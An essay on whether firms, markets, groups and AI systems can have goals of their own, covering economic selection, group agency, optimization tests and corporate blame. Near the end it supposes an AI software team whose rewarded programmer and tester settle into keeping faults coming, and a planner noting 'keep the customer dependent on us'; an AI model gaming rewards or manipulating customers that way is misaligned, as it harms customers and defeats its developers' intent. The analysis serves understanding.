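The economist Armen Alchian proposed in 1950 that firms might end up doing what is profitable even if none of them had worked out how. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be travelling after a while. In the same way, firms that happen to make money stay in business, and others copy them.

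In 1953, Milton Friedman used this kind of argument to defend economic models in which firms maximize profit. He compared firms to the leaves on a tree, which grow as if each were deliberately seeking as much sunlight as possible. Friedman thought a businessman didn't need to solve the economist's equations, but was unlikely to stay in business for long if he regularly acted very differently from someone who had solved them.

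Alchian's argument supports only the weaker conclusion that a firm must make some profit to survive. He stressed that it need not make the largest possible profit, just as the travellers in his example need only enough petrol to keep going. A firm must maximize profit to survive only if rivals who do better would otherwise take its customers.

In 1964, Sidney Winter examined what else the argument needs. Firms must have lasting habits, because if a firm chooses well by luck this year and badly the next, selection has nothing to preserve. Unlike a moth, which keeps its colour and passes it on, a company may change its policy with every new manager. Profitable firms must also grow. If an owner spends the profits on himself, his better methods won't spread unless others copy them. When successful firms grow, they change the prices everyone faces, so the policy that made them successful may no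 longer be the best. Competition can also select only among policies that some firm has tried.

Even when all these conditions hold, selection can be very slow. Suppose two groups of firms start out equal in size, and one earns 10 per cent a year on its capital while the other earns 8. If both reinvest everything, the first group takes about 120 years to become nine times as large as the second. If it pays out the extra 2 per cent as dividends, the two groups stay equal in size. Debt can speed up selection, since a firm that can't repay its lenders may close within months. Takeovers can too, because a buyer can improve a badly run firm and profit from the increase in its value.

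### Profits that firms leave behind

If the law or competition turned companies into maximizers, large retailers would be a good place to see it, because they have experienced managers and detailed sales records. Yet DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019) found in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, although customers and local competitors vary widely from store to store.

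An example with invented figures shows why charging the same price in every store can reduce profit. A chain pays $1 for a jar of sauce. At a price of *p* dollars, its store in a rich suburb sells 300 − 100*p* jars a day, and its store in a poorer town sells 200 − 100*p*. The most profitable prices are $2 in the suburb and $1.50 in the town, which earn $100 and $25 a day, or $125 in total. The most profitable single price is $1.75, which earns $112.50, a tenth less.

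DellaVigna and Gentzkow used sales data to estimate how strongly customers in different stores respond to prices, and calculated what each chain could have earned. The median chain gave up $16 million a year. *The Effects of Uniform Pricing by US Retail Chains* (2018), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version of the paper, put the loss at 7 to 9 per cent of profit and suggested that chains accept it to save on management.

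Some of this loss may not be real. Besides inertia among managers, DellaVigna and Gentzkow discuss the chains' concern for their brand image. Shoppers who find the same jar cheaper across town may feel cheated and go elsewhere, and a chain with one price everywhere may avoid local price wars. But inertia could explain uniform pricing even if no manager had checked whether it was more profitable, and since most chains price this way, few rivals are in a position to punish them for it.

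Sales data can only suggest what a company would gain by changing how it operates. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested this directly in "Does Management Matter?" (2013), an experiment with large textile firms near Mumbai. Many of the plants had rubbish on the floor, kept poor track of their yarn stocks and rarely recorded why cloth came out flawed. The researchers listed 38 basic management practices, such as regular maintenance and daily meetings about defects. They randomly assigned 14 plants to receive five months of free help from consultants. Six others received only a one-month diagnosis, to provide comparable data.

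The plants that received the full help went from using about a quarter of the practices to nearly two-thirds. Their productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year, and the researchers estimated that each plant gained roughly $300,000 a year in profit. The firms had gone without this profit for years, mostly because their owners hadn't heard of the practices or didn't believe they would help.

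Competition had not closed these firms either. Better management led firms to open more plants within three years. But owners tended to trust only relatives with senior jobs, so the supply of suitable relatives limited how far even a well-run firm could expand. The number of men in the owner's family predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management did. When the researchers returned about eight years later, the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, often after a manager left. Winter's conditions about lasting habits and growth therefore held only in part.

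Twenty plants in one industry are a small sample, and family firms in India may differ from companies with professional managers. But the Indian owners would have kept the money themselves, so they had a strong reason to want it.

### Smarter organizations, messier behaviour?

A company can also pursue several goals at once, unlike a paperclip maximizer. The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) tested a general version of this idea, which he calls the "hot mess theory": the more intelligent something is, the less it behaves as if it is pursuing one consistent goal.

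Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 volunteers who all had or were working towards a doctorate. Most had experience in neuroscience and machine learning. Four drew up lists with a total of 60 entries, made up of AI models, living things, well-known people and institutions such as companies and governments. Five ranked the entries by intelligence. Six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well one could explain each entry's behaviour as an attempt to optimize a single fixed goal. He didn't tell the volunteers his hypothesis, and nobody ranked the entries on both qualities. In every category, including organizations, entries that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence.

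He calls this a pilot experiment, and it measured opinions about organizations rather than their behavior. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. They may also have mistaken plans they didn't understand for confusion. One rater judged every organization to be more intelligent than any individual person because organizations consist of people.

One commenter on a later critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, agreed that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though far more capable. Another replied that the survey question mixed at least two ideas. A company with a search engine, a video site and a phone business may be hard to sum up in one goal even if it doesn't work against itself.

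A less coherent organization can still do harm. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to the survey under *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, objected that even a rather incoherent agent can harm a weaker one. Sohl-Dickstein concedes something similar, suggesting that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its ability multiplied by the fraction of that ability it applies coherently. A startup with an ability of 10 and a fraction of 0.9 would score 9, while a giant company with an ability of 1,000 and a fraction of 0.3 would score 300.

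Sohl-Dickstein and others replaced opinions with measurements in a study of language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model's error is all bias if it chooses the same wrong answer every time, but much of the error is variance if its answers scatter. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, when a model always fails in the same way, to 1, when its failures follow no pattern.

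The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Long attempts were also more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, though about equally accurate, so the pattern isn't only due to hard questions taking longer.

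On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, they were equally or more incoherent, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but a system that acts in the world often can't undo a step and try again.

According to the critique, a rock is perfectly coherent by this measure, and a model with almost no errors can count as highly incoherent. With a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001, for example, the total error is tiny but nearly all of it is variance. The measure therefore can't show on its own whether a model is dangerous. It also requires a clear right answer. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks involved no serious mistake in specifying the goal, but they warn that bias could dominate where developers train a model towards the wrong goal.

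The distinction also helps describe companies, if we treat maximum profit as the right answer. A chain that charges one price everywhere misses the most profitable prices in the same direction every week, and the Indian plants neglected the same practices for years. Both are cases of bias rather than erratic behavior. The companies had stable habits that cost them money, and a paperclip maximizer able to notice such habits would have dropped them.

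### Where the pressure is strongest

Companies are still under steady pressure to make a profit, because a firm that keeps losing money must eventually find someone to cover its losses or close. How strong that pressure is depends on the firm's rivals. Ready-mixed concrete plants, for example, can sell only to builders nearby, because wet concrete soon hardens. Chad Syverson's 2004 study of American plants found that where they stood closer together and customers could easily switch, average productivity was higher and fewer very inefficient plants survived.

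The pull is also stronger where managers can see what a decision costs. A chain's accounts show whether its prices as a whole are too low to cover its costs, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow found that differences in average prices between chains were broadly in line with what would be most profitable. To set the best price in each store, managers would have to estimate how many more jars they would sell there for 20 cents less, which invoices don't show. If prices have stayed uniform because these estimates are expensive to make, cheap pricing software could move chains closer to maximum profit, even if their managers care about money no more than before.

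## Can a group have a goal that none of its members has, and how could one tell?

Pricing software could make a retail chain act more as if its goal were profit, without changing what anyone in the chain wants. Whether the chain would then have a goal of its own depends on what it takes for a group to have one.

### A plan that every member opposes

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives an example of a company that adopts a plan all its members oppose. Three people who own the workshop they work in have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a device that protects them from electric shocks. They agree that buying it makes sense only if the danger is serious, the device would work and they can bear the loss of pay.

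| | Serious danger? | Would it work? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | no | yes | no |
| Ben | no | yes | yes | no |
| Cara | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | yes | no |

If they vote on the last question alone, they turn the plan down unanimously. But if their rules require them to vote on each of the three reasons separately and buy the device if all three pass, each reason wins by two votes to one and the workshop buys it. One of them orders the device, another books an electrician, and if the electrician doesn't turn up, they look for another. All three are working towards a result that none of them thinks is worth the money.

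A group might want such a rule because voting on every question separately can make it contradict itself. The workshop's minutes would record that the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable, but that the workshop won't buy the device. In 2002, Pettit and Christian List proved that no voting rule always gives a group a complete and consistent set of answers if it counts all votes equally and settles every question in the same way, looking only at the votes on that question. The proof assumes that members may hold any consistent views.

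The proof is short for three people. Ann thinks the danger is serious and the device works, Ben accepts only the danger, and Cara accepts only the device. Two of them believe in the danger, two believe in the device, and two deny that both claims are true. If two votes are enough to settle a question, the group accepts each claim but denies that both are true. If two votes aren't enough, the single opposing vote must win, because the group has to give some answer, and the group then denies each claim but accepts that both are true.

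In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit say that an agent needs some representation of how things are and of how it wants them to be, and the capacity to act on both. A group agent is an organization whose procedures let it do this as one body. To stay consistent, it usually has to settle some questions by vote and derive the rest, as the workshop did. Its aims still depend entirely on its members, so List and Pettit don't need to assume a separate group mind. But nobody could work out the workshop's decision from what the members think of the purchase itself.

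The workshop's plan is fragile, though. If Ann sees how the vote will go, she can claim that the danger isn't serious, and the purchase fails by one vote. The three could also change their rules. A goal that no member has seems more likely to last in a large organization, where engineers assess the danger, suppliers vouch for the device, accountants decide what the firm can afford, and perhaps nobody sees all three answers together.

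Peter French made an earlier case for corporate intentions in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979). He argued that a company has an internal decision structure, made up of an organization chart that shows who answers to whom and a set of rules for recognizing which decisions count as the company's. French imagined three Gulf Oil executives deciding whether the company should join a uranium cartel. If they follow the procedure and their decision to join fits established policy, Gulf Oil joins for its own reasons, whatever the executives' private reasons for their votes. A mob has no such structure, so French would not say that it makes decisions.

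John Danley replied that the official structure often doesn't show how a company makes decisions. A plan may pass the board only because two directors settled it over lunch. This is a good reason to study what people do as well as the official structure, but it doesn't count against group goals in general, since an informal procedure can also produce a policy that outlasts the people who agreed on it.

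List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compares organizations with AI systems because both can be goal-directed agents without being human. He tentatively defends the view that some AI systems might, like companies, qualify as responsible moral agents. The comparison helps separate having a goal from having feelings about it. The workshop can pursue the device without feeling any concern for safety beyond what Ann, Ben and Cara feel.

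### Predicting the whole or predicting the parts

Daniel Dennett's test, which he began to develop in the early 1970s, can be applied to a group without reading the minutes of its meetings. To take the "intentional stance" towards a system is to assume that it has beliefs and aims, work out what it ought to do given them, and predict that it will do that. For Dennett, a system we can reliably predict this way has beliefs and aims in the only sense that matters. Someone playing against a chess computer could in theory predict its moves by following the current through its circuits or reading its program, but it is far easier to assume that it wants to win and expect a good move.

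The test would be worthless if everything passed it. Dennett rules out a lectern, for example. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, and it does stay put, but this story predicts nothing that people didn't already know.

He also imagined Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he telephones an order for 500 shares. If they don't see that he could have placed the same order with different movements, they have missed a real pattern. So has an observer who tracks every email in a company but never notices that the company is trying to enter the Spanish market. When one manager resigns, another takes over, and the search for premises in Madrid continues.

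In Alexander's story of the polluted lake, attributing a goal to the owners works better than attributing one to the lake. The hypothesis that the lake wants pollution correctly predicts that more owners will disconnect their filters. But if filters cost less than $1 a month to run, the owners would use them and the lake would become clean. Assuming that the owners want money predicts both outcomes, while the lake's supposed desire has to change to fit the second.

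Dennett's test does not always show whose goal a group is pursuing. If a company's staff do exactly what its sole owner says, the company may be easy to predict by treating it as an agent, but the owner's aims are enough to explain what it does. To find out whether the company would carry on in the same way without him, one would have to remove him or examine its procedures.

### Design without a designer

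An older tradition explains apparent purposes without assuming that anyone had them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick used the term "invisible-hand explanation" for one that shows how something that looks designed came about without anyone intending it. A standard example is the economist Carl Menger's account of money. A farmer with a cow to sell may not find anyone who has what he needs and wants a cow, so he takes something easier to trade, such as salt or silver, and exchanges that later. The more people do this with silver, the easier it becomes to trade, until everyone accepts it as money without anyone having had to invent money.

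Edna Ullmann-Margalit pointed out in "Invisible-Hand Explanations" (1978) that these explanations answer two different questions. Menger's account explains how an institution began. Others explain why an institution survives, for instance by showing that groups with it do better than groups without it. A useful institution may have begun by decree, and one that arose by accident may survive because a government protects it. So even if nobody designed a market, somebody may now be keeping it as it is.

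Nozick also described the reverse, a "hidden-hand" explanation, which traces apparently unconnected facts to somebody's secret plan. Conspiracy theories and accurate accounts of price-fixing both have this form.

Jon Elster attacked explanations that account for something by benefits nobody planned. Suppose a writer claims that capitalism keeps workers in debt to prevent strikes, because workers with large debts are less willing to strike. If no employer planned this, the writer is explaining the debt by its benefits. Elster held that such an explanation is legitimate only if the debt really does reduce strikes and this benefits some group. Those who produce the effect must not intend it, and those who benefit must not recognize that the debt causes it. The benefit must also sustain the debt through a causal loop that includes the group that benefits.

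The last condition is the hardest to meet. It might hold if factories in indebted towns had fewer strikes, earned more and therefore expanded there, and if the new workers then took out mortgages too. A writer needs evidence of each step to have an explanation, and without it has shown only that debt is convenient for employers. Natural selection provides such a loop in biology, but Elster thought social scientists could seldom point to one.

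G. A. Cohen objected that people can have good evidence for such an explanation before they know the mechanism. Naturalists could see that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, long before Darwin explained how this happened. Cohen's point is fair where the evidence includes comparisons, for example between birds that fly and birds that don't. But many of the same naturalists wrongly inferred from the bones' function that a designer had intended it.

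In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Samir Okasha distinguishes treating an organism as an agent from treating selection as one, which helps to avoid that mistake with companies too. In Alchian's account of competition, some surviving firms may have habits that work for reasons no manager knows. A biologist would treat such a firm the way Okasha treats a cactus with spines, and ask what each habit is for. But the firm's useful habits don't show that competition has the goal of producing efficient firms, just as the spines don't show that the desert has the goal of producing spines.

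The unity of purpose that Okasha requires can fail even within an organism. Male house mice that carry one copy of a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype pass it on to about nine in ten of their offspring instead of half. The DNA spreads this way even though mice with two copies often die before birth or, if male, are sterile. Similarly, a firm that promotes whoever signs the most contracts may soon have a sales department made up of people who are good at signing customers the firm loses money on.

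### Is a system's purpose whatever it does?

The management theorist and cybernetician Stafford Beer proposed a shortcut, "the purpose of a system is what it does". He explained the maxim in an address at the University of Valladolid, published as *What is cybernetics?* (Beer, 2002). *POSIWID* (Manning, 2020) quotes him as saying that it states a bald fact and is a better starting point than "familiar attributions of good intentions". In a passage quoted by the trade magazine Quality Digest, Beer says that a good observer works out a system's purpose from its actions and the state they lead to.

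Readers have interpreted the maxim in very different ways. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends assuming from the start that a system's results are exactly what it was designed to produce, so that "the machine is never broken". The engineer nelhage (2025) connects the maxim with a warning against looking for a single root cause in a complicated system. Only Dash's version implies anything about what the designers intended.

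In 2025 Alexander attacked the maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID). He argued that New York's buses emit a lot of carbon dioxide without that being their purpose, and that a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients does not have the purpose of curing only two-thirds. *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (Alexander, 2025) suggests judging a supposed purpose by the predictions it yields. If the hospital learned of a cheap and easy way to cure more patients, it would eventually adopt it. If somebody then proposed bringing the cure rate back down to 66 per cent by getting a doctor to start drinking again, the hospital would fire that person. This is close to Dennett's test, although Alexander uses it to defend the ordinary meaning of "purpose".

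Many of Scott Alexander's readers defended a milder claim than the maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does". If an organization keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, perhaps it is succeeding at another one. Alexander agrees that this is worth considering, but says the maxim makes it sound like the only possibility. His example is homelessness in San Francisco, where, as he understands it, some groups try to build shelters and others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. Each group does roughly what it says, and together they prolong the problem. Calling them one system whose purpose is to preserve homelessness makes their disagreement harder to see.

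Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, argues that individuals have goals and systems have purposes. An institution's founders, present leaders and staff may all want different things, so it is unclear whose goals should count as its purpose. Reddy looks at the institution's structure instead. Rapid innovation is not the purpose of a civil service that rewards caution and slowness, even if its leaders sincerely want it. He grants that the maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does" works badly for hospitals and armies, whose results depend on how hard the problem is. It works better where an organization could get different results by changing its own rules.

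That condition deals with the hospital example but not the bus example. The transit authority could reduce its emissions by changing what it buys, and until it does, the emissions are as regular as the bus service. Reddy also asks what problem a system solves, which counts against treating the emissions as the system's purpose, but the answer depends on what passengers and officials want from buses, not only on what the buses do.

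Leah Libresco Sargeant, one of Alexander's commenters, asked a better question: if a system could do the good without the bad, would it switch? A transit authority that would run electric buses at the same price isn't aiming to emit carbon dioxide. Alexander worries that the question may have no answer for a charity whose board, staff and donors would all accept a lower-paid chief executive while the chief executive would not. List and Pettit's approach suggests that if the board has the power to cut the salary and would use it, the charity would switch, and the chief executive's objection is one member's opinion.

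Alexander accepts that talk of purpose makes more sense for systems without a designer, if one needs to use the word at all. A commenter quotes the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who held that one should deduce a system's purpose from its behavior, not its stated goals. But when another commenter compares the maxim to Moloch, Alexander asks what it would mean to say that the purpose of two countries is to have an arms race. He doubts that the two countries even count as a system.

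### Knock it off course and see if it comes back

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system without referring to purposes. Such a system moves towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. Builders and the house they are working on fit this definition, since if someone knocks down a wall at night, the builders put it up again in the morning. A set of moving billiard balls does not, because nudging one changes where they all end up and nothing brings them back.

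Flint's simplest example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, measures how far the square of the guess is from 2 and takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error. If somebody changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, it still returns to about 1.414. Not every starting number works, though Flint says any will do. From −1, the program ends at −1.414, and from 100 each correction overshoots by more than the last. The example therefore also illustrates his point that every such system has a limit beyond which it no longer recovers.

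Flint compares systems by what they can recover from. A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom after a push, but not if someone puts a barrier in its way. A robot whose goal is to keep the ball at the bottom would lift it over the barrier. Flint also asks how small a change would give the system a different target. Altering a few bits in the robot's memory could make it move the ball somewhere else, whereas without the robot somebody would have to reshape the valley.

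A company resembles the robot in this respect. Its board can give ten thousand employees a new target with one paragraph in the minutes, and they will find ways round obstacles that the board never thought of. The lake also returns to its old state after inspectors reconnect the filters, but a government outside the lake had to give it a new target through its $300 charge.

Flint counts a growing tree as an optimizing system because it keeps growing upwards after losing a branch, but he does not call it an agent or claim that every optimizing system has a goal. An epidemic that flares up again whenever a town relaxes its quarantine could also meet his definition. Kenton and colleagues point out that the definition does not specify which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is its surroundings.

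### Change what its actions lead to

Flint moves the system away from its target, whereas Kenton and colleagues test it by changing the consequences of its behaviour and giving it a chance to learn of the change. If the behaviour then changes, they disconnect it from its consequences. An agent should then stop responding, because nothing it does makes a difference.

A further step identifies the agent's goal. The mouse on the ice chooses its direction partly by how slippery the floor is. But if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cares about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

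The test gives different results for a lake with a thousand owners and a lake with one. Suppose a company buys all the farms. It would run every filter, because that earns $700,000 a month instead of nothing. Suppose the waste then becomes less harmful, so that each unfiltered farm costs every farm 20 cents a month instead of $1. Disconnecting a filter now does $200 of damage in total and saves $300, so the company disconnects them all and earns $800,000. A thousand separate owners would run no filters in either case, so as a group they do not respond to total profit, although each owner responds to his own.

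The owners' moves raise a potential function, but the lake doesn't have the goal of maximizing it either, because the owners can stop short of its maximum. If a foundation offered every owner $400,000 a month as long as all thousand filters were running, the potential would be higher with every filter on ($400,000) than with every filter off ($299,000). But an owner who reconnected his filter alone would lose $299 and win nothing, so the lake would stay polluted if each owner acted separately. If the owners could talk to each other, they would surely soon sign a pact, which would be the beginning of an organization.

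Kenton and colleagues' paper gives the example of a pair of programs that engineers often use to train AI systems. One program, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The other, the actor, takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic's score depends only on the accuracy of its predictions, and the actor's only on how high the critic rated the action it took, so neither program has high reward as its objective.

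Suppose going left brings a reward of 2 and going right a reward of 5, while the critic starts by predicting 4 for left and 3 for right. The actor goes left and gets 2, so the critic lowers its prediction for left to 2. The actor then goes right and gets 5, so the critic raises its prediction for right to 5. From then on, the pair goes right every time. If an engineer swaps the two rewards, the pair will eventually go left.

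The pair pursues reward although neither member does, so a group of machines can have a goal that none of its parts has. Kenton and colleagues warn that an analyst who treats the critic as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. Whether the pair pursues reward also depends on how its parts interact. If the critic had started by predicting 1 for going right, the actor would have kept going left, because the critic learns only about actions the actor tries. Engineers usually prevent this by making the actor try other actions occasionally.

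Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the test's results depend on which variables the analyst includes. The actor and the critic are two agents in a fully detailed model but one agent in a coarser model. Their method also can't tell a perfectly united team from an individual. When a robot and a human want exactly the same outcome, it attributes all their decisions to a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake to correct in later work.

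### Agents made of agents

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit wants a theory that covers a group and its members at once. Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* calls the whole a superagent and its members subagents, and focuses on cases where it is useful to treat both as agents. For example, a company may want its employees to be more loyal, while the employees want the company to leave their weekends alone. Game theory mostly studies relations between agents on the same level, which *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* calls "horizontal". That announcement, from Kulveit's research group, proposes to study the "vertical" relations between a composite agent and its parts.

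Kulveit has no formal test for when a collection becomes an agent, so in practice he uses Dennett's informal one. In *Hierarchical Agency*, he says he wants a mathematics in which the whole and its parts are the same type of object. A theory that treats voters as agents but the result of their vote as something else would not qualify. He compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers each understood part of it.

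A review published with Kulveit's post sketches a simple model. In it, a choice shows intent if it could be the single best choice for someone with some set of beliefs and wishes. Two players can each choose heads, choose tails or flip a coin, and both flip. Either player alone might have a good reason to flip, such as facing an opponent who would predict any fixed choice. But a single mind controlling both players would have nobody to outguess. Flipping both coins would give it the average of the four possible results, and it could do at least as well by picking the best of the four. Each player therefore shows intent, but the pair does not. If both choose heads, the pair shows intent too.

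The model is far from describing a company, and the reviewer calls it extremely simplistic. The pair also meets its test for intent rather easily, since two strangers who both happened to choose heads would pass. But the model does show that a group made up entirely of agents need not itself be an agent.

### Four systems and four tests

The table applies the tests to the lake, a stock market, a company and a team of AI agents that repairs software. The team is an AI organization, meaning that its members have assigned roles and a common task. It has a planner that assigns the work, a programmer and a tester. Its entries describe how such a team might work and are not based on measurements.

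| | Does treating it as one agent improve predictions? (Dennett) | Does it return to a target after a disturbance? (Flint) | Does it adapt when its actions have different effects? (Kenton and colleagues) | Can it form and revise aims as one body? (List and Pettit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Polluted lake** | Rarely; the owners' interests predict more | Yes, towards no filters | The owners do, but the lake ignores total profit | No |
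| **Stock market** | Rarely; traders want different things | For some prices, and often slowly | The traders do | No, though the exchange that runs it can |
| **Company** | Usually | Yes, unless it loses too much money or too many people | Yes, in decisions that somebody reviews | Yes |
| **AI team with a planner** | Often, while the planner keeps it on task | Yes, if it checks its work | Yes, if results reach the planner | Possibly, if a shared record of the aim guides its members |

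The test results differ most for the lake, which passes Flint's test and fails the others. One would expect this from an optimizer without a goal-holder.

The stock market is harder to judge, because Flint's test needs a target that one can state in advance, and nobody knows the right price of most shares. Royal Dutch and Shell came close to providing such a target. They shared their profits 60 to 40 for most of the twentieth century, so Royal Dutch's shares should together have been worth one and a half times Shell's. In a 1999 paper, Kenneth Froot and Emil Dabora showed that Royal Dutch had traded as much as 35 per cent below that level and 15 per cent above it. Traders who bought the cheaper share and sold the more expensive one pushed the prices back towards the ratio, but this could take years, so the market was a weak optimizer even with an unusually clear target.

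A company does well on all four tests for some of its decisions but not for others. The retail chains that charge the same price in rich suburbs and poorer towns fail Kenton and colleagues' test store by store, because the local price doesn't respond to the local customers. They come closer to passing it for their overall price level. So it may be misleading to ask whether a company is an agent without specifying which decisions.

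The result for the AI team could change if its developer removed the planner and rewarded the programmer for every repair and the tester for every fault it finds. The programmer would then have no reason to write code that needs no repairs. The pair might settle into a steady supply of small faults, which would come back if somebody cleaned up the code. By Flint's test, the team would be optimizing for something, but neither program would have to represent "more faults" as an aim, and the team would have no procedure for adopting an aim.

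*A Phylogeny of Agents*, a research proposal, goes further and suggests that a fully automated firm can be aligned and misaligned at the same time, depending on what kind of agent one takes it to be. This could happen with the two programs, since each does exactly what its developer rewards while the customer gets software that keeps breaking. Once one specifies whose behaviour one is judging and whom it should serve, the contradiction disappears, but how one describes the system still affects how to fix it. If a planner had written "keep the customer dependent on us" in its notes, the developer could delete that line. Without a planner, the developer has to change the rewards.

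## Does blaming the system excuse the people inside it?

A developer who rewards one program for every repair and another for every fault it finds can truthfully say that neither program intends to produce bad software. This explains the faults but doesn't excuse the developer, who chose the rewards. Most people who blame a system have less control over it than this developer does. For example, Steve, the first owner on the lake to disconnect his filter, did not decide what a filter costs, and the head of an AI company did not decide how many rivals it would have.

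Pressure is sometimes an excuse. In English criminal law, duress is a defence to most crimes if someone threatened the accused with death or serious injury and a reasonable person might have given in too. Fear of losing customers doesn't count. Everyday moral judgement is more lenient. Steve's farm was profitable when he began to pollute, so many people would blame him more than an owner who polluted only when faced with bankruptcy, though both gained the same amount.

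### How people judge a group that seems to have a mind

Financial journalists write that the Dow "fought its way upward" or that the Nasdaq "dropped off a cliff". In *Metaphors and the market*, Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006) tested whether such phrases affect what investors expect. They showed Cornell undergraduates how the Nasdaq index had moved on six days, with a short comment on each day. For some students, the comments described the index as acting. For others, they described it as an object moved by outside forces or used no metaphor. The students then predicted the next day's closing level on a scale from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher).

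Students' average prediction after rising days, minus their average after falling days, shows how strongly they expected a trend to continue. Among those who saw the prices as a graph, the difference was 1.51 points when the comments described the index as something that acts, 0.55 when they described it as an object and 0.42 when they used no metaphor. Morris and colleagues treat the extra confidence as a bias, because one day's movement in the market does not predict the next day's.

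The reason the wording had this effect is less clear. The students' own predictions followed what they thought the commentator expected, so they may have taken "climbed" as a sign that he was confident. Morris and colleagues reply that such a sign should work equally well whether the prices appear in a graph or a table, and the effect was weaker with tables. But for the students' own predictions, that difference could easily have been due to chance. The paper also reports 64 participants, while its statistical tests imply about 108.

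If the result holds for other topics, describing the AI race as a creature with a will might make people more certain that the race will continue. This is a guess, since the students judged only share prices.

In a 2012 paper, two psychologists had 24 people rate 20 groups and their average members, with groups including McDonald's, the New York Yankees and all Facebook users. The more a group seemed to have a mind of its own, the less its average member seemed to have one. The correlation was −0.60, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

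The psychologists then described student clubs to 62 people and varied how close-knit each club sounded. In one version, everybody in the drama club came from the same town in Michigan and lived in the same house. In another, the members came from all over the world and lived all over the city. On a scale from 1 to 7 for having a mind, people rated close-knit clubs 4.48 and loose ones 3.15. They rated the average member of a close-knit club 5.43 and the average member of a loose one 6.05.

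People who saw a mind in the group held the average member of a close-knit club more responsible for the club's actions than the average member of a looser one (4.49 against 3.38). They held members of both kinds of club about equally responsible for their own actions. Members were held less responsible for their own behaviour only in an experiment with animated fish. The samples were small and the clubs had done nothing wrong, but the results suggest that treating a company as an agent can lead people to blame employees who had no say in its decisions, which is a different mistake from excusing those who did. Participants judged the average member, so we can infer little about how people judge a chief executive.

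In four experiments, Rai and Diermeier (2015), in *Corporations are Cyborgs*, found that participants thought companies could have intentions but couldn't feel pain. Participants were angry at companies that did wrong but felt no sympathy for companies that were wronged. They did sympathize if they had been senior executives, or if the researchers described Google in human terms.

It is easy to be angry with a company, but punishing it may not satisfy anyone. *CEOs imbue organizations with feelings, increasing punishment satisfaction and apology effectiveness* starts from the idea that people often want wrongdoers to suffer, and companies seem unable to suffer. In a race or a market, there is even less to punish. Who deserves blame still depends on what particular people did and knew.

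### What the tobacco executives knew

Telling the history of the cigarette industry as a story about Moloch leaves out what the executives knew and an agreement between the companies. In that story, a company that admitted its product caused cancer would have lost customers to companies that denied it, so all of them denied it. This is roughly right about the motive.

The US government sued the cigarette makers under RICO, a law against racketeering. In August 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies on most points. She wrote that they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for more than 50 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.

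The D.C. Circuit (2009), the federal court that heard the appeal, summarized the evidence. In 1953, the presidents of five cigarette companies met to plan a response to public worry about smoking, and they jointly hired a public relations firm. They agreed that no company would try to win customers by suggesting its cigarettes were less dangerous than the others'. In January 1954, the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement across the country. For more than forty years, they maintained that nobody had proved that smoking caused lung cancer.

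Competition might have pushed the companies the other way, since a company that could show its cigarettes were safer would have had good reason to advertise it. Alexander's cure for Moloch is coordination, but here the companies coordinated to keep smokers from learning the truth. They did later promote low-tar brands to worried smokers, but by the early 1970s they knew that smokers made up for the missing nicotine by puffing more often and inhaling more deeply.

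Kessler's findings also cover individual executives. In a 1971 television interview, Philip Morris president Joseph Cullman denied that cigarettes were a danger to pregnant women or their babies. The company's head of research had given him contrary information two years earlier. The head of public relations at the Tobacco Institute, a trade body, warned the institute's president that a court might find the industry was "making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes". William Farone, a scientist who worked at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified that executives discussed how to respond to the evidence on disease but never disputed it with him.

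One company, Liggett, changed course. It admitted that smoking was addictive and caused cancer, restricted its advertising and helped the authorities in their cases against its rivals. Kessler found that it had left the conspiracy. Liggett may have had less to lose than Philip Morris, because it sold mainly discount cigarettes and did little traditional advertising. But its example makes it hard to argue that the other companies had no choice.

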